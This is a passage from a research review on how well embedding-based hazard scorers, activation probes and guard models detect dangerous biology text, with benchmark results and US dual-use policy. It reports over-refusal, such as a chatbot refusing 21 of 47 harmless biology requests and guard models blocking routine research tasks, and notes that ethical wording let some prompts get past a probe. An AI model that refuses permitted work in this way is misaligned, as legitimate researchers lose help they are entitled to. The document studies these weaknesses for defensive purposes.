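| Average harmless example | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

A threshold of 0.7 flags the harmless methods section and misses the hazardous passage. No other threshold would get both right, because the two are in the wrong order. The hazardous passage has eight times as much actionable detail, and its lead of 0.7 on that number is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 points. The methods section leads by 0.6 on topic, which is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. (Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 would change the scores but not the order.)

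This would not be apparent from the training data. The two classes average 0.84 and 0.11, so a test on similar data would probably show excellent results.

In general, any average difference between the training classes enters the direction. When the direction is the difference of means, its weight on each number in the embedding equals the gap between the two class averages for that number, whatever caused the gap. If the hazardous examples come from journals and the harmless ones from web pages, the direction will partly measure academic style. If the hazardous examples are longer, older or more often translated, it may measure those things too. *Reflex-Guard* took its harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so it was open to this problem.

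Logistic regression has no reason to ignore topic either, when topic helps to predict the training labels.

In a real embedding, a subject such as virology affects many of the numbers at once, and each number responds to many properties of the text. No single number represents topic or detail, so the owner of a real scorer can't look up their weights, such as 0.8 for topic and 0.3 for detail, or remove the effect of topic by deleting one number.

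### Embeddings crowded into a cone

Raw cosine similarities have another problem, which affects thresholds. If embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine near 0. According to *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, the typical deviation would be about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 384 dimensions, that is about 0.05.

Most embeddings tend to crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. Suppose two unrelated texts have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. If the encoder adds a third number that is 3 for every text, they become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and their cosine rises to 0.9. The range from unrelated to identical texts is now only 0.9 to 1.

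The size of this effect varies greatly from one encoder to another. Kim and colleagues found that random pairs of prompts had an average cosine of 0.09 with one version of Sentence-BERT and 0.72 with the smallest version of Sentence-T5. They correct for this with

adjusted similarity = (cosine − m)/(1 − m)

where m is the average for random pairs. A raw cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.78 with the first encoder, a strong match, and only 0.28 with the second. With E5, 83% of the sentence pairs in a standard test set reach 0.8. A threshold copied from one encoder to another could flag almost everything or almost nothing.

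Text length can also shift the scores. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) recommends estimating how much of any trend in similarity would arise from length alone. The same check would make sense for a hazard scorer that handles both abstracts and full papers.

An encoder with a high average cosine can still be useful, because the threshold can be raised to match. The largest Sentence-T5 model had an average cosine of 0.66 for random pairs, yet it grouped harmful prompts by type better than any of the other ten encoders. The correction formula doesn't change the order of the scores.

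Similarity rankings get worse when a few directions account for most of the variation in the embeddings. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared cosine with eighteen other measures on nineteen encoders and seven datasets. The most extreme case was GPT-2, an early language model. One of the 768 numbers in its embeddings accounted for 41% of the variance, and the average cosine between random pairs of sentences was 0.996.

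On the ten well-spread encoders, no measure beat cosine by a useful margin. On the nine crowded ones, the best alternative raised the rank correlation with human labels by an average of 0.055, from a low 0.324. The best alternatives limit the influence of any single very large number, for example by comparing only the order of the numbers in each embedding.

Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance. Cosine's correlation on the crowded encoders rose from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions made little difference. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered it slightly, because those directions held real information. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of crowding from that of whatever else the removed directions contain, but it is fairly strong evidence that crowding causes cosine's poor performance.

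For a hazard direction, the two kinds of crowding have different effects. A component that every text shares cancels out when the harmless mean is subtracted from the hazardous one. The component can still add the same constant to every score, but moving the threshold takes care of that. (Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 makes the cancellation only approximate.)

A direction with a lot of variation doesn't cancel when one class mean is subtracted from the other. If the two classes differ even slightly along it, it adds noise to every difference-of-means score, while logistic regression can give it less weight. This may partly explain why logistic regression beat the difference of means by a wider margin on Qwen activations than on text encoders in Kadadekar's audit, since Parupudi found Qwen2.5-7B to be crowded.

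### Can a cosine be arbitrary?

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more radical objection. It shows that in some models the cosine between two embeddings depends on a choice that training leaves open. The proof covers linear models of the kind used to recommend films, in which each user and each film has an embedding and the dot product of the two predicts whether the user will like the film.

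Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (3, 1). The predictions are 4 and 2, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we divide the second number by 10 for every film and multiply it by 10 for every user, the films become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the user becomes (3, 10). The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the films is 0.98. Doing the same to the first number instead would make the cosine −0.98.

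The penalty used to keep the model simple determines whether training permits this freedom. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of weights, every such rescaling is an equally good solution. In one case that Steck and colleagues work out, a valid choice of scale gives every pair of different films a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies to the user and film embeddings separately, rescaling changes the total penalty, so the cosines are unique. Even then, nobody has shown that they are the best measure of similarity.

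The proof covers only these linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but they don't demonstrate this. They suggest training directly on cosine similarity as a remedy, which contrastive learning commonly does, so the objection is weak for most modern text encoders. It is stronger for the activations of a language model, which isn't trained to make the cosines between them meaningful.

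Parupudi's results mostly fit this division, although the shape of the embeddings mattered more than the training method. Other measures beat cosine on E5-Mistral, an encoder whose embeddings were crowded together even though it was trained on cosine. Cosine held up on multilingual BERT, a plain language model with well-spread embeddings. A team that wants to use cosine would do better to measure how much of the variance is in a single dimension than to rely on how the model was trained.

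### What cosine misses, a classifier may find

The best reply to all these criticisms is that they concern cosine similarity, not the embeddings themselves. Cosine similarity uses every number in the embedding without reweighting, while a trained direction can give more weight to the numbers that matter for the task.

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, show that the closeness of two embeddings can be a poor guide to whether they carry the same information. They represented each sentence in two ways, as the average of its token embeddings and as the embedding of a special summary token. In a model called Electra, the two versions were almost at right angles, yet simple linear classifiers performed about equally well on both across many tests of grammar and meaning. In RoBERTa, the two versions were nearly parallel, but on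 one grammar task classifiers scored 0.70 with the average and 0.34 with the summary token. Nastase and Merlo tested raw language models and deliberately left out encoders tuned for similarity, so the mismatch may be smaller for the encoders that hazard scorers use.

Cao provides more direct evidence from tuned encoders. Without changing the encoders, Cao measured how much each number in the embedding helped to separate paraphrases from negations, then gave the helpful numbers more weight in the cosine. The test was to pick the true paraphrase from three candidates full of negations and antonyms. With only 200 training examples, the reweighting raised average accuracy across eight encoders from 59% to 74%. The embeddings already contained the information, but ordinary cosine gave it too little weight. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that match text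 with images. Adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by about 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction, but the usual comparison made poor use of the shift.

Kadadekar's audit gives some evidence that embeddings contain information about hazard that closeness to a safe prototype doesn't capture, since logistic regression did much better than closeness on the same embeddings. The choice of model also matters. *Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026) argues that a model trained to recognise unsafe text can represent signs of intent that a general encoder misses, such as whether a prompt asks for a procedure. It therefore joins the embeddings from the two models into one.

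The embeddings in the two-number example also contained the information needed. The direction (0, 1) would score the hazardous passage 0.8 and the methods section 0.1. Training produced (0.8, 0.3) instead because topic separated the training examples so well.

But real embeddings may not contain everything a scorer needs. When Cao raised the number of training examples from 200 to 1,000, accuracy rose by only about one point, to 75%. More examples of the same kind would therefore not have fixed the remaining errors, which came from the encoders or the simplicity of the method. Negation is also easier to detect than hazard, because a single word usually marks it, whereas no word marks the missing step that makes a dangerous protocol useless.

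## How often are harmless texts flagged?

The share of harmless texts that a scorer flags, its false positive rate, depends mostly on which harmless texts it is tested on. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, four probes flagged 0% to 3% of everyday requests but, at the same threshold, 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

Most of the evidence covers short chatbot prompts and probes on language models' activations. Less of it covers text encoders and guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. A result for one kind of scorer may not hold for another, and none of the studies below measured a hazard direction on passages from scientific papers.

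### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Most of the alarming but harmless prompts come from two benchmarks. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. One is about how to kill a Python process, meaning a running program. The questions cover ten types, with 25 for each, and the types resemble those in Kim and colleagues' test of text encoders.

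Small edits to these questions then produced 200 unsafe ones, such as how to kill a person. Alarming words therefore appear in both the safe and unsafe questions, so a scorer that relies only on those words will do badly.

XSTest was originally designed to test chatbots. Researchers still use its questions, but its published refusal rates describe models from 2023 that are now obsolete. Llama 2 with its original instructions refused 38% of the safe questions outright, and GPT-4 refused 6%. Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 questions about safe contexts such as video games, even when its reply mentioned the game. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to oversensitivity to particular words and phrases.

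OR-Bench is a larger benchmark whose safe and toxic prompts are not matched pairs. One part has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation process labeled safe, and another has 655 that it labeled toxic. The labels come from this process rather than from independent experts, so some of the "harmless" prompts may be harmful, and a scorer would be right to flag those.

### What four probes flagged

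Marios Tsatsos, an independent researcher, trained the four probes on the activations that XSTest's 450 questions produced in base models, which are language models not yet tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations. Each probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos then ran the probes on OR-Bench and on 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold, p = 0.5.

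| Base model | Toxic prompts | Harmless but alarming prompts | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 29% | 0% |

Every probe flagged toxic prompts more often than harmless prompts that sound dangerous, by 24 to 52 percentage points, so the scores contain some information about harm. But a chatbot company that blocked requests using one of these probes would reject roughly a third of those harmless prompts and still let through 19% to 41% of the toxic ones.

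The choice of harmless texts changes the AUC just as much, so a developer who tested only against the ordinary instructions would think the probes were nearly perfect. The four AUCs ranged from 0.944 to 0.998 with those instructions as the harmless class, but from 0.669 to 0.840 with the alarming prompts.

To measure how much the activations add, Tsatsos also trained classifiers on the prompt text alone. The best one is a logistic regression on counts of overlapping three- to five-character sequences, with rare sequences given more weight, so its only information about meaning comes from spelling.

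On XSTest, Tsatsos held out one type of question at a time, together with its unsafe counterparts, so that no classifier could succeed by memorising that type's vocabulary. The text classifier reached an average AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. This is good evidence that the probes use more than the words in the question.

On OR-Bench, the text classifier's AUC was 0.640, and the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20. The Llama-3.1-8B probe had the smallest lead, and its confidence interval overlaps the text classifier's. On prompts unlike its training data, that probe may detect little that a spelling-based classifier would miss.

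Thresholds transferred even worse than rankings. For each probe, Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe questions, then applied it to OR-Bench. These thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because those prompts scored lower than XSTest's unsafe questions.

Overfitting probably accounts for part of that gap. The probes had 3,584 to 5,120 weights but only 450 training questions, so they could fit those questions almost perfectly. Tsatsos seems to have set the thresholds on the same questions. Classifiers tend to give more extreme scores to their training examples than to new ones, so a threshold set on held-out questions might have transferred better, though we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

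### Reusing a probe on a newer model

The study mainly tested whether a probe still works after a change of model. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to two models developed from that base model. One was a chatbot, trained further on instructions and human feedback. The other was a reasoning model made by distillation, which here means further training on text that a stronger model wrote.

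The extra training had rotated the difference of means between unsafe and safe questions by 17 to 35 degrees. A simple calculation suggests that this should hurt. Suppose that the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, and let d be the distance between their averages divided by that spread. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the direction that separates the classes rotates away from the probe by an angle θ, d shrinks to d · cos θ. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a d of 1.81. A rotation of 35 degrees would cut d to 1.48 and the AUC to 0.85.

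The measured changes in AUC were much smaller, between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

The rotation also had little to do with safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a question starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

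The false positive rate was less stable than the AUC. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts, up from 29% to 42% on the base models. A general rise in scores would explain this, because it would push more prompts over the threshold without changing their ranking. The threshold therefore needs rechecking on each new model, even if the probe still ranks prompts well.

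### When a probe learns phrasing

XSTest is an unusually demanding training set because alarming words appear in both its harmful and its harmless prompts. Many earlier probes were trained on harmful and harmless prompts from separate collections. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined such probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

The probes were more than 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. Naive Bayes classifiers that only counted words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100% on the same data, and usually more than 95%. High accuracy on such data is therefore little evidence that a probe detects harm.

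The probes did much worse on other harmless prompts:

| Harmless test prompts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions from an unfamiliar collection | 5–21% |
| Safe questions from XSTest | 40–80% |
| Harmful prompts with the dangerous words replaced | 63–92% |
| Some of those harmless prompts, rephrased | 0–17% |

The last two rows come from one experiment. Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts while keeping the grammar and length the same, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of the harmless versions. When the model then rephrased the harmless versions from two collections without changing their meaning, the share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%.

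The probes had apparently learned how harmful prompts are usually worded. Rephrasing may also have made the prompts resemble the ordinary instructions in the training data in other ways, such as length or polish, but those would still be differences of style.

Some probes flagged harmless texts more often than harmful ones. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10% of the harmless instructions from the unfamiliar collection but none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, which it also hadn't been trained on. Its harmful training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions, so it may have learned to associate harm with question phrasing.

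Changing the layer or replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network made little difference. Yet when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the language models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones and that the probes fail to use this ability. That is plausible, but the models were asked about prompts from the original collections, where even word counts did well, and not about the reworded prompts that the probes misclassified.

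Differences in training data seem to explain much of the contrast between Wang and colleagues' results and Tsatsos's. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions, whereas probes trained on XSTest had an AUC of about 0.9 on types of XSTest question left out of their training.

Better training data doesn't remove every error caused by single words. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences. This category is broader than hazard because it also includes topics such as medical advice. They removed training examples that a word-counting classifier could label from a few telltale words.

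Even so, their probe flagged a message from someone who had gone through the emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and asked if that was wrong. When the team deleted the word "emergency", the probe no longer flagged the message. Wording can also lower the score. Prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering" could get past the probe, apparently because of the ethical language.

These examples come from about 100 prompts that McKenzie and colleagues wrote to look for weaknesses. They show that one word can tip a score, but not how often that happens.

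In the main tests, at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. Detection rates this low would be hard to guess from the probes' average AUC, which was above 0.91. Real conversations would probably be even harder to classify, because the team removed ambiguous cases from the test data.

### Harmless biology

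Biology is a hard test because harmless and dangerous work can involve the same organisms, methods and vocabulary. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) uses a benchmark of 47 sets of three biology requests. The requests in each set share a topic but differ in risk, and they include a harmless one and a dual-use one. The main measure is selectivity, the share of dual-use requests that a safeguard stops minus the share of harmless requests it stops. A safeguard that stops either every request or none has a selectivity of zero.

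One of the safeguards was Granite Guardian HAP 38M, IBM's 38-million-parameter toxicity classifier. Because it is fine-tuned, it provides no direct evidence about hazard directions. It scored each request together with an answer from Gemini 3.5 Flash or o4-mini. Mahato chose its thresholds on a separate set of legitimate biology questions so that it would stop no more than 20% of them, with a margin for sampling error.

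On new questions from that set, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.4% of the exchanges with Gemini and 7.7% of those with o4-mini. It flagged none of the matched requests, whether harmless or dual-use, so its selectivity was zero.

This is weak evidence against small classifiers in general. Developers train toxicity classifiers to recognise abusive language, and a dangerous biology request can be polite. The classifier also read only the first 512 tokens of each exchange. On the matched benchmark, 134 of the 141 exchanges with Gemini and 105 of the 141 with o4-mini reached that limit. The classifier could not read both the harmless and the dual-use exchange in full in any of the sets.

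Mahato also tested a hand-written scorer that gives points for certain phrases and formats, such as requests for exact parameters and answers with numbered steps. Before Mahato adjusted its threshold, this scorer intervened on 72% of the legitimate questions, a figure that includes questions the models' providers had already refused. It stopped harmless matched requests slightly more often than dual-use ones.

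Turning off numbered-step detection changed 37% of the scorer's decisions. Clear instructions for routine experiments also use numbered steps, so a scorer that counts them as a sign of danger will penalise helpful answers.

Even a selective safeguard can block a lot of harmless work. Claude Opus 4.5, with any protections its provider applies, refused all 47 dual-use requests, but it also refused 21 of the 47 harmless ones. On another benchmark, which has 104 pairs of risky and harmless requests, it refused 92 of the risky ones and 31 of the harmless ones. It refused none of 107 routine laboratory questions.

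These refusals could come from a classifier, the model's own training, or both. The same system had a false positive rate of 0%, 30% or 45%, depending on which harmless biology questions Mahato used.

In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the company LatchBio reports a small test of its own, which it adapted from a benchmark it had also built. It gave six guard models 40 routine research tasks, with the data files pasted into the prompts. Each model classified each task three times, and LatchBio counted the majority result.

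Llama Guard 4 refused 22 of the 40 tasks, Qwen3Guard refused 14, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard refused 11 each, and Nemotron refused 5. The sixth model, Mistral's Shieldstral, produces a score instead of a verdict, and at its strictest threshold it refused more than half the tasks. With only 40 tasks, these rates are rough. For example, 22 refusals out of 40 could reflect a true rate between about 40% and 69%.

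The most-refused tasks all named a disease or a well-known hazard. Five of the six models refused a toolkit for engineering *Salmonella*, a gene drive against malaria, a study of how a meningitis virus binds, and a cloning task for a mouse model of multiple sclerosis. Four refused a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio suspects that the models react to the names rather than the work. The multiple sclerosis task supports this, because the disease isn't infectious. But LatchBio doesn't report testing this by removing the names, as McKenzie and colleagues did with "emergency".

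The models often gave irrelevant reasons for their decisions. Qwen3Guard classed the malaria gene drive as sexual content, and Llama Guard 4 classed the Ebola test as abuse of a code interpreter. The pasted data may have caused some of the refusals. WildGuard sometimes responded to long DNA sequences by repeating a phrase instead of giving a verdict, which suggests that these inputs were very unlike its training data.

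### From test prompts to ordinary traffic

None of these rates predicts how many false alarms a working system would raise, because benchmark writers choose prompts that sound alarming. The rate in practice depends on how common such prompts are. If a is the share of harmless messages that sound alarming, then

false positive rate = a × (rate on alarming messages) + (1 − a) × (rate on ordinary messages)

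Tsatsos's probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 35% of the alarming prompts and 1% of the ordinary instructions. At those rates, it would flag about 1.3% of all harmless messages if 1% of them sound alarming, 4.4% if 10% do, and 18% if half do. The studies above don't measure how many harmless messages sound alarming, but the share is surely much higher for a virology laboratory than for a general chatbot. Real messages on sensitive subjects may also be easier to judge than prompts written to confuse a filter.

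An overall rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. When 10% of harmless messages sound alarming, those messages account for about 80% of the false alarms. A company could report a rate of 4.4% while blocking one in three questions that a biologist asks its chatbot for work.

These studies tested too few texts to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough for a large service, even on ordinary messages. If a scorer flags none of N harmless texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. For 500 instructions, that upper limit is 0.6%, or 6,000 false alarms per million harmless messages.

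### Text encoders and scientific papers

False positive rates for text encoders differ just as widely, from about 5% for Ahmed and colleagues' prompt filter to more than 70% in Kadadekar's audit. The audit's high recall explains part of the gap, but more of it is probably because the audit's harmless examples were much closer in subject to the unsafe ones.

Scientific papers could produce more or fewer false alarms than chatbot prompts. A methods section contains no requests, so it lacks the phrasing that caused false alarms in Wang and colleagues' probes. But it contains many steps, quantities and organism names. Numbered steps caused false alarms in Mahato's hand-written scorer, and disease names may have done the same in the guard models in LatchBio's test. A paper on a dangerous virus also shares its subject with the hazardous training examples, which is enough to raise its score on many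 hazard directions.

Measuring a scorer's false positive rate directly would take fairly little work once its direction and threshold are set. The test needs only harmless passages, such as methods sections from published vaccine research, so nobody has to handle dangerous text. The sample would have to be large, because showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 passages without a single flag. Someone would also have to confirm that the passages are harmless, and experts in virology may disagree about that.

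## What makes a passage hazardous, and who decides the labels?

Two virologists can read the same methods section and disagree about whether it is dangerous, because hazard combines several properties and people weigh them differently. The table lists five of these properties, some of which are much easier to judge from a passage than others.

| Property | Question to ask | Can a reader tell from the passage? |
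|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad could the harm be? | Usually, if it names the agent or the target |
| Actionable detail | Could someone carry out the steps? | Partly. Anyone can see the steps, but only an expert may notice that one is wrong or missing |
| Added knowledge | How much of it is already public? | No. Someone has to search other sources |
| Remaining barriers | What skill, equipment and materials would a person still need? | Partly. The text may list materials, but readers differ in what they have |
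| Purpose | What does the reader want to do? | Rarely. A chatbot prompt may state a purpose, truthfully or not. A paper gives only its author's |

A hazard score can therefore reflect added knowledge or the reader's purpose only through indirect signs. For example, a scorer might learn that "for the first time" suggests new knowledge, but authors also use that phrase about harmless discoveries. The amount of knowledge a passage adds also changes over time. A passage about an unpublished method becomes less hazardous once textbooks cover the method, but the passage's embedding stays the same.

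### Three passages about one virus

These invented passages are all about the same livestock virus. One is a history, one is a safety protocol, and one mentions a method without describing it.

> In the 1950s a state laboratory studied the virus as a weapon. The programme closed after nine years, and the army destroyed its stocks.

> Staff must handle the virus inside a sealed cabinet, wear two pairs of gloves and report any spill to the safety officer within ten minutes.

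> The team found a way to make the virus spread more easily between animals. The journal has withheld the method.

The worst harm the virus could do is roughly the same in each case, but the other properties differ. The history contains no steps and, if it draws on published archives, adds nothing to public knowledge. A reader who wanted to misuse the virus would still need a sample, a laboratory and a method.

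The safety protocol has the most detail, including numbers, but the detail helps people avoid infection. An attacker might also want that protection, though standard safety manuals already explain how to get it.

The passage about the withheld method gives no steps either, but it reveals that the change is possible. That is useless to a novice but might give a well-equipped laboratory a reason to try. The passage doesn't show whether the team was working on a vaccine or a weapon.

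A hazard direction that mostly tracks topic would give all three passages similar scores. A scorer that rewards steps and quantities, as Mahato's hand-written one did, would probably rank the safety protocol highest. Most experts would probably rank the withheld method highest, but they could reasonably disagree about whether to label it "hazardous". Real requests can be just as ambiguous. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* that some of the concerning requests that got past their BioSafe-Guard classifier look like ordinary protein design.

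### What the US rules restrict

People who label text often borrow their definitions from government policy. The usual term is "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. In 2024, the US government introduced a policy covering both this research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff interpreted the policy, note that the government quickly rescinded it.

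The White House approved a replacement policy on July 20, 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness. The new policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities.

Under *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from NIH, the main US funder of medical research, life sciences research counts as dangerous if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven listed outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, undermining vaccines or immunity, increasing transmissibility, changing the range of hosts and recreating an extinct agent, according to Clemson University's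 *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones centre on the potential consequences of the research. The new approach is closer to what a hazard label should capture, but it is harder to apply because predicting an experiment's consequences takes judgement that checking a list does not.

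Experts disagree about that judgement. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy's case-by-case review of borderline work, because no list could cover every possibility. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The article also reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 as possibly dangerous concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The boundaries aren't settled yet, because agencies have 120 days, running into November 2026, to publish guidance.

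Even a precise policy would be an imperfect source of labels for text, because it covers research rather than passages. The team whose method was withheld made a virus more transmissible, so its work might well count as dangerous gain-of-function research. Printing the whole method wouldn't have changed that classification, but it would have made the paper far more hazardous to release. ASPR's page says the policy isn't intended to stop researchers from publishing basic or applied research. The policy also leaves most purely computational biology eligible for funding, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor that work instead.

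The rules for synthetic DNA are changing in a similar way. Ram (2026) explains in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from October 13, 2026, companies must catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble a listed one. The promised guidance had not appeared by October 2. Cosine similarity to known hazards measures resemblance, so it could miss a dangerous sequence or text unlike them.

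### How a language model flagged 232 preprints

Sharma and colleagues applied the 2024 definitions to biology preprints on bioRxiv. Of the 52,713 titles and abstracts, 2,361 (4.5%) matched their word list. The language model GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria concerned dual-use research and three potential pandemic pathogens. The team devised the other five to capture technical detail, such as production methods.

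GPT-4.1 scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. Sharma and colleagues flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3. They flagged 114 papers on a dual-use criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on a detail criterion, for a total of 232 after accounting for overlap. If they flagged the same share of the remaining matches, the total would be about 550 papers, or 1% of the collection.

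The scale used by Sharma and colleagues measures how clearly an abstract shows that a criterion applies, so a minor hazard can score 5 if it is stated openly. It would be a mistake to treat all 232 flagged papers as dangerous, and the team explicitly doesn't. One of the pandemic criteria requires only that the research involve a pathogen that could spread widely among people, so a vaccine study could easily meet it. Of the flagged papers, 86 met a pandemic criterion but none of the dual-use ones. The team had no large set of expert labels to compare the results with.

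They did measure whether GPT-4.1 gave the same answers each time, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two runs each flag three of 100 papers, but only one paper is on both lists. The runs disagree on 4% of the papers. Chance alone would produce a disagreement of about 5.9%, so alpha is only 0.32. The study used a version for ordered scores, in which a gap between 1 and 5 counts as a larger disagreement than a gap between 1 and 2.

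Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha measure, recommends a value of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1's alphas ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, and eight of the 17 reached 0.67 after rounding. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. The study reports that gpt-oss-120b reached 0.67 on ten criteria, but only five of the alphas it lists are that high.

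GPT-4.1 was more consistent on whether a paper involved a potential pandemic pathogen (0.78) than on most other criteria, and this is largely a question about topic. It was least consistent on routes for making or acquiring an agent (0.33) and on details relevant to weapons (0.40), which bear more directly on whether a text is actionable. These low scores may partly reflect how rarely such details appear in abstracts, because a few disagreements about a rare property can lower alpha sharply, as in the example. One criterion about details, on genetic modification, reached 0.73, though.

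A high alpha also wouldn't show that the scores are right, because a model that always flagged papers mentioning Ebola and no others would have an alpha of 1.

The choice of model may matter more than the variation between runs. Across all 17 criteria, GPT-4.1's scores averaged 1.162 and gpt-oss-120b's averaged 0.19 on the same kind of screened papers. The 232 flags come from GPT-4.1 alone, and gpt-oss-120b would presumably have produced far fewer at the same threshold. The size of the gap is uncertain because a chart in the study shows most of GPT-4.1's scores at zero and few at 1 or above, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.162.

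As controls, Sharma and colleagues scored 500 random biology preprints that the word list had rejected, which averaged 0.020, and 500 random papers from a server that mostly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, which averaged 0.001. They also showed that all the averages were well below the 2.5 expected from random scoring, but any scorer that mostly gives zeros would pass that test.

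The controls are good evidence that the models detect relevant subjects, but much weaker evidence that they detect hazard within a subject. Testing that would require harmless papers on the same pathogens, such as vaccine trials, with labels from experts.

### Scoring the parts of harm separately

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, try to make such judgements more consistent by splitting harm into parts. Their benchmark has 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 harmless ones from 12 fields, and it scores chatbots' replies with

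S = H × R × (E + N)/8

H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the chatbot refuses and 1 otherwise. E is "executability", how close the reply comes to a workable plan, and N is "net-new risk", how much the reply adds to what is easy to find. E and N both run from 1 to 4. R would always be 1 for a document, because refusal doesn't apply.

The formula still gives the subject a lot of weight. A reply about the most severe subject with nothing usable in it scores 5 × (1 + 1)/8 = 1.25, while a complete and novel guide to a subject in the lowest severity class scores 1 × (4 + 4)/8 = 1. That order may be right, but a scorer trained on S would partly learn to score the topic.

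Three language models set H by majority vote, following written rules that combine how strictly regulators control the substance or technique with the apparent intent of the question. A defensive question always gets 1, however dangerous the substance. On a sample of 360 questions, the models' labels matched experts' exactly 91% of the time and were never off by more than one level. Labeling severity therefore seems to take fairly little effort once somebody has written the rules. But the models can only judge intent from a question's wording, and an attacker could phrase a question defensively.

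To test the other parts, Li and colleagues had three doctoral candidates rate the replies to each of 173 questions in their field.

| What the experts rated | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Overall harm, from 1 to 5 | 0.568 |
| Executability | 0.811 |
| Net-new risk | 0.768 |
| Score combined by the formula | 0.832 |

Li and colleagues argue that experts giving an overall rating must weigh executability against consequences, and that each does this differently. This fits the example of the withheld method, where one person might focus on how severe the harm could be and another on the missing steps.

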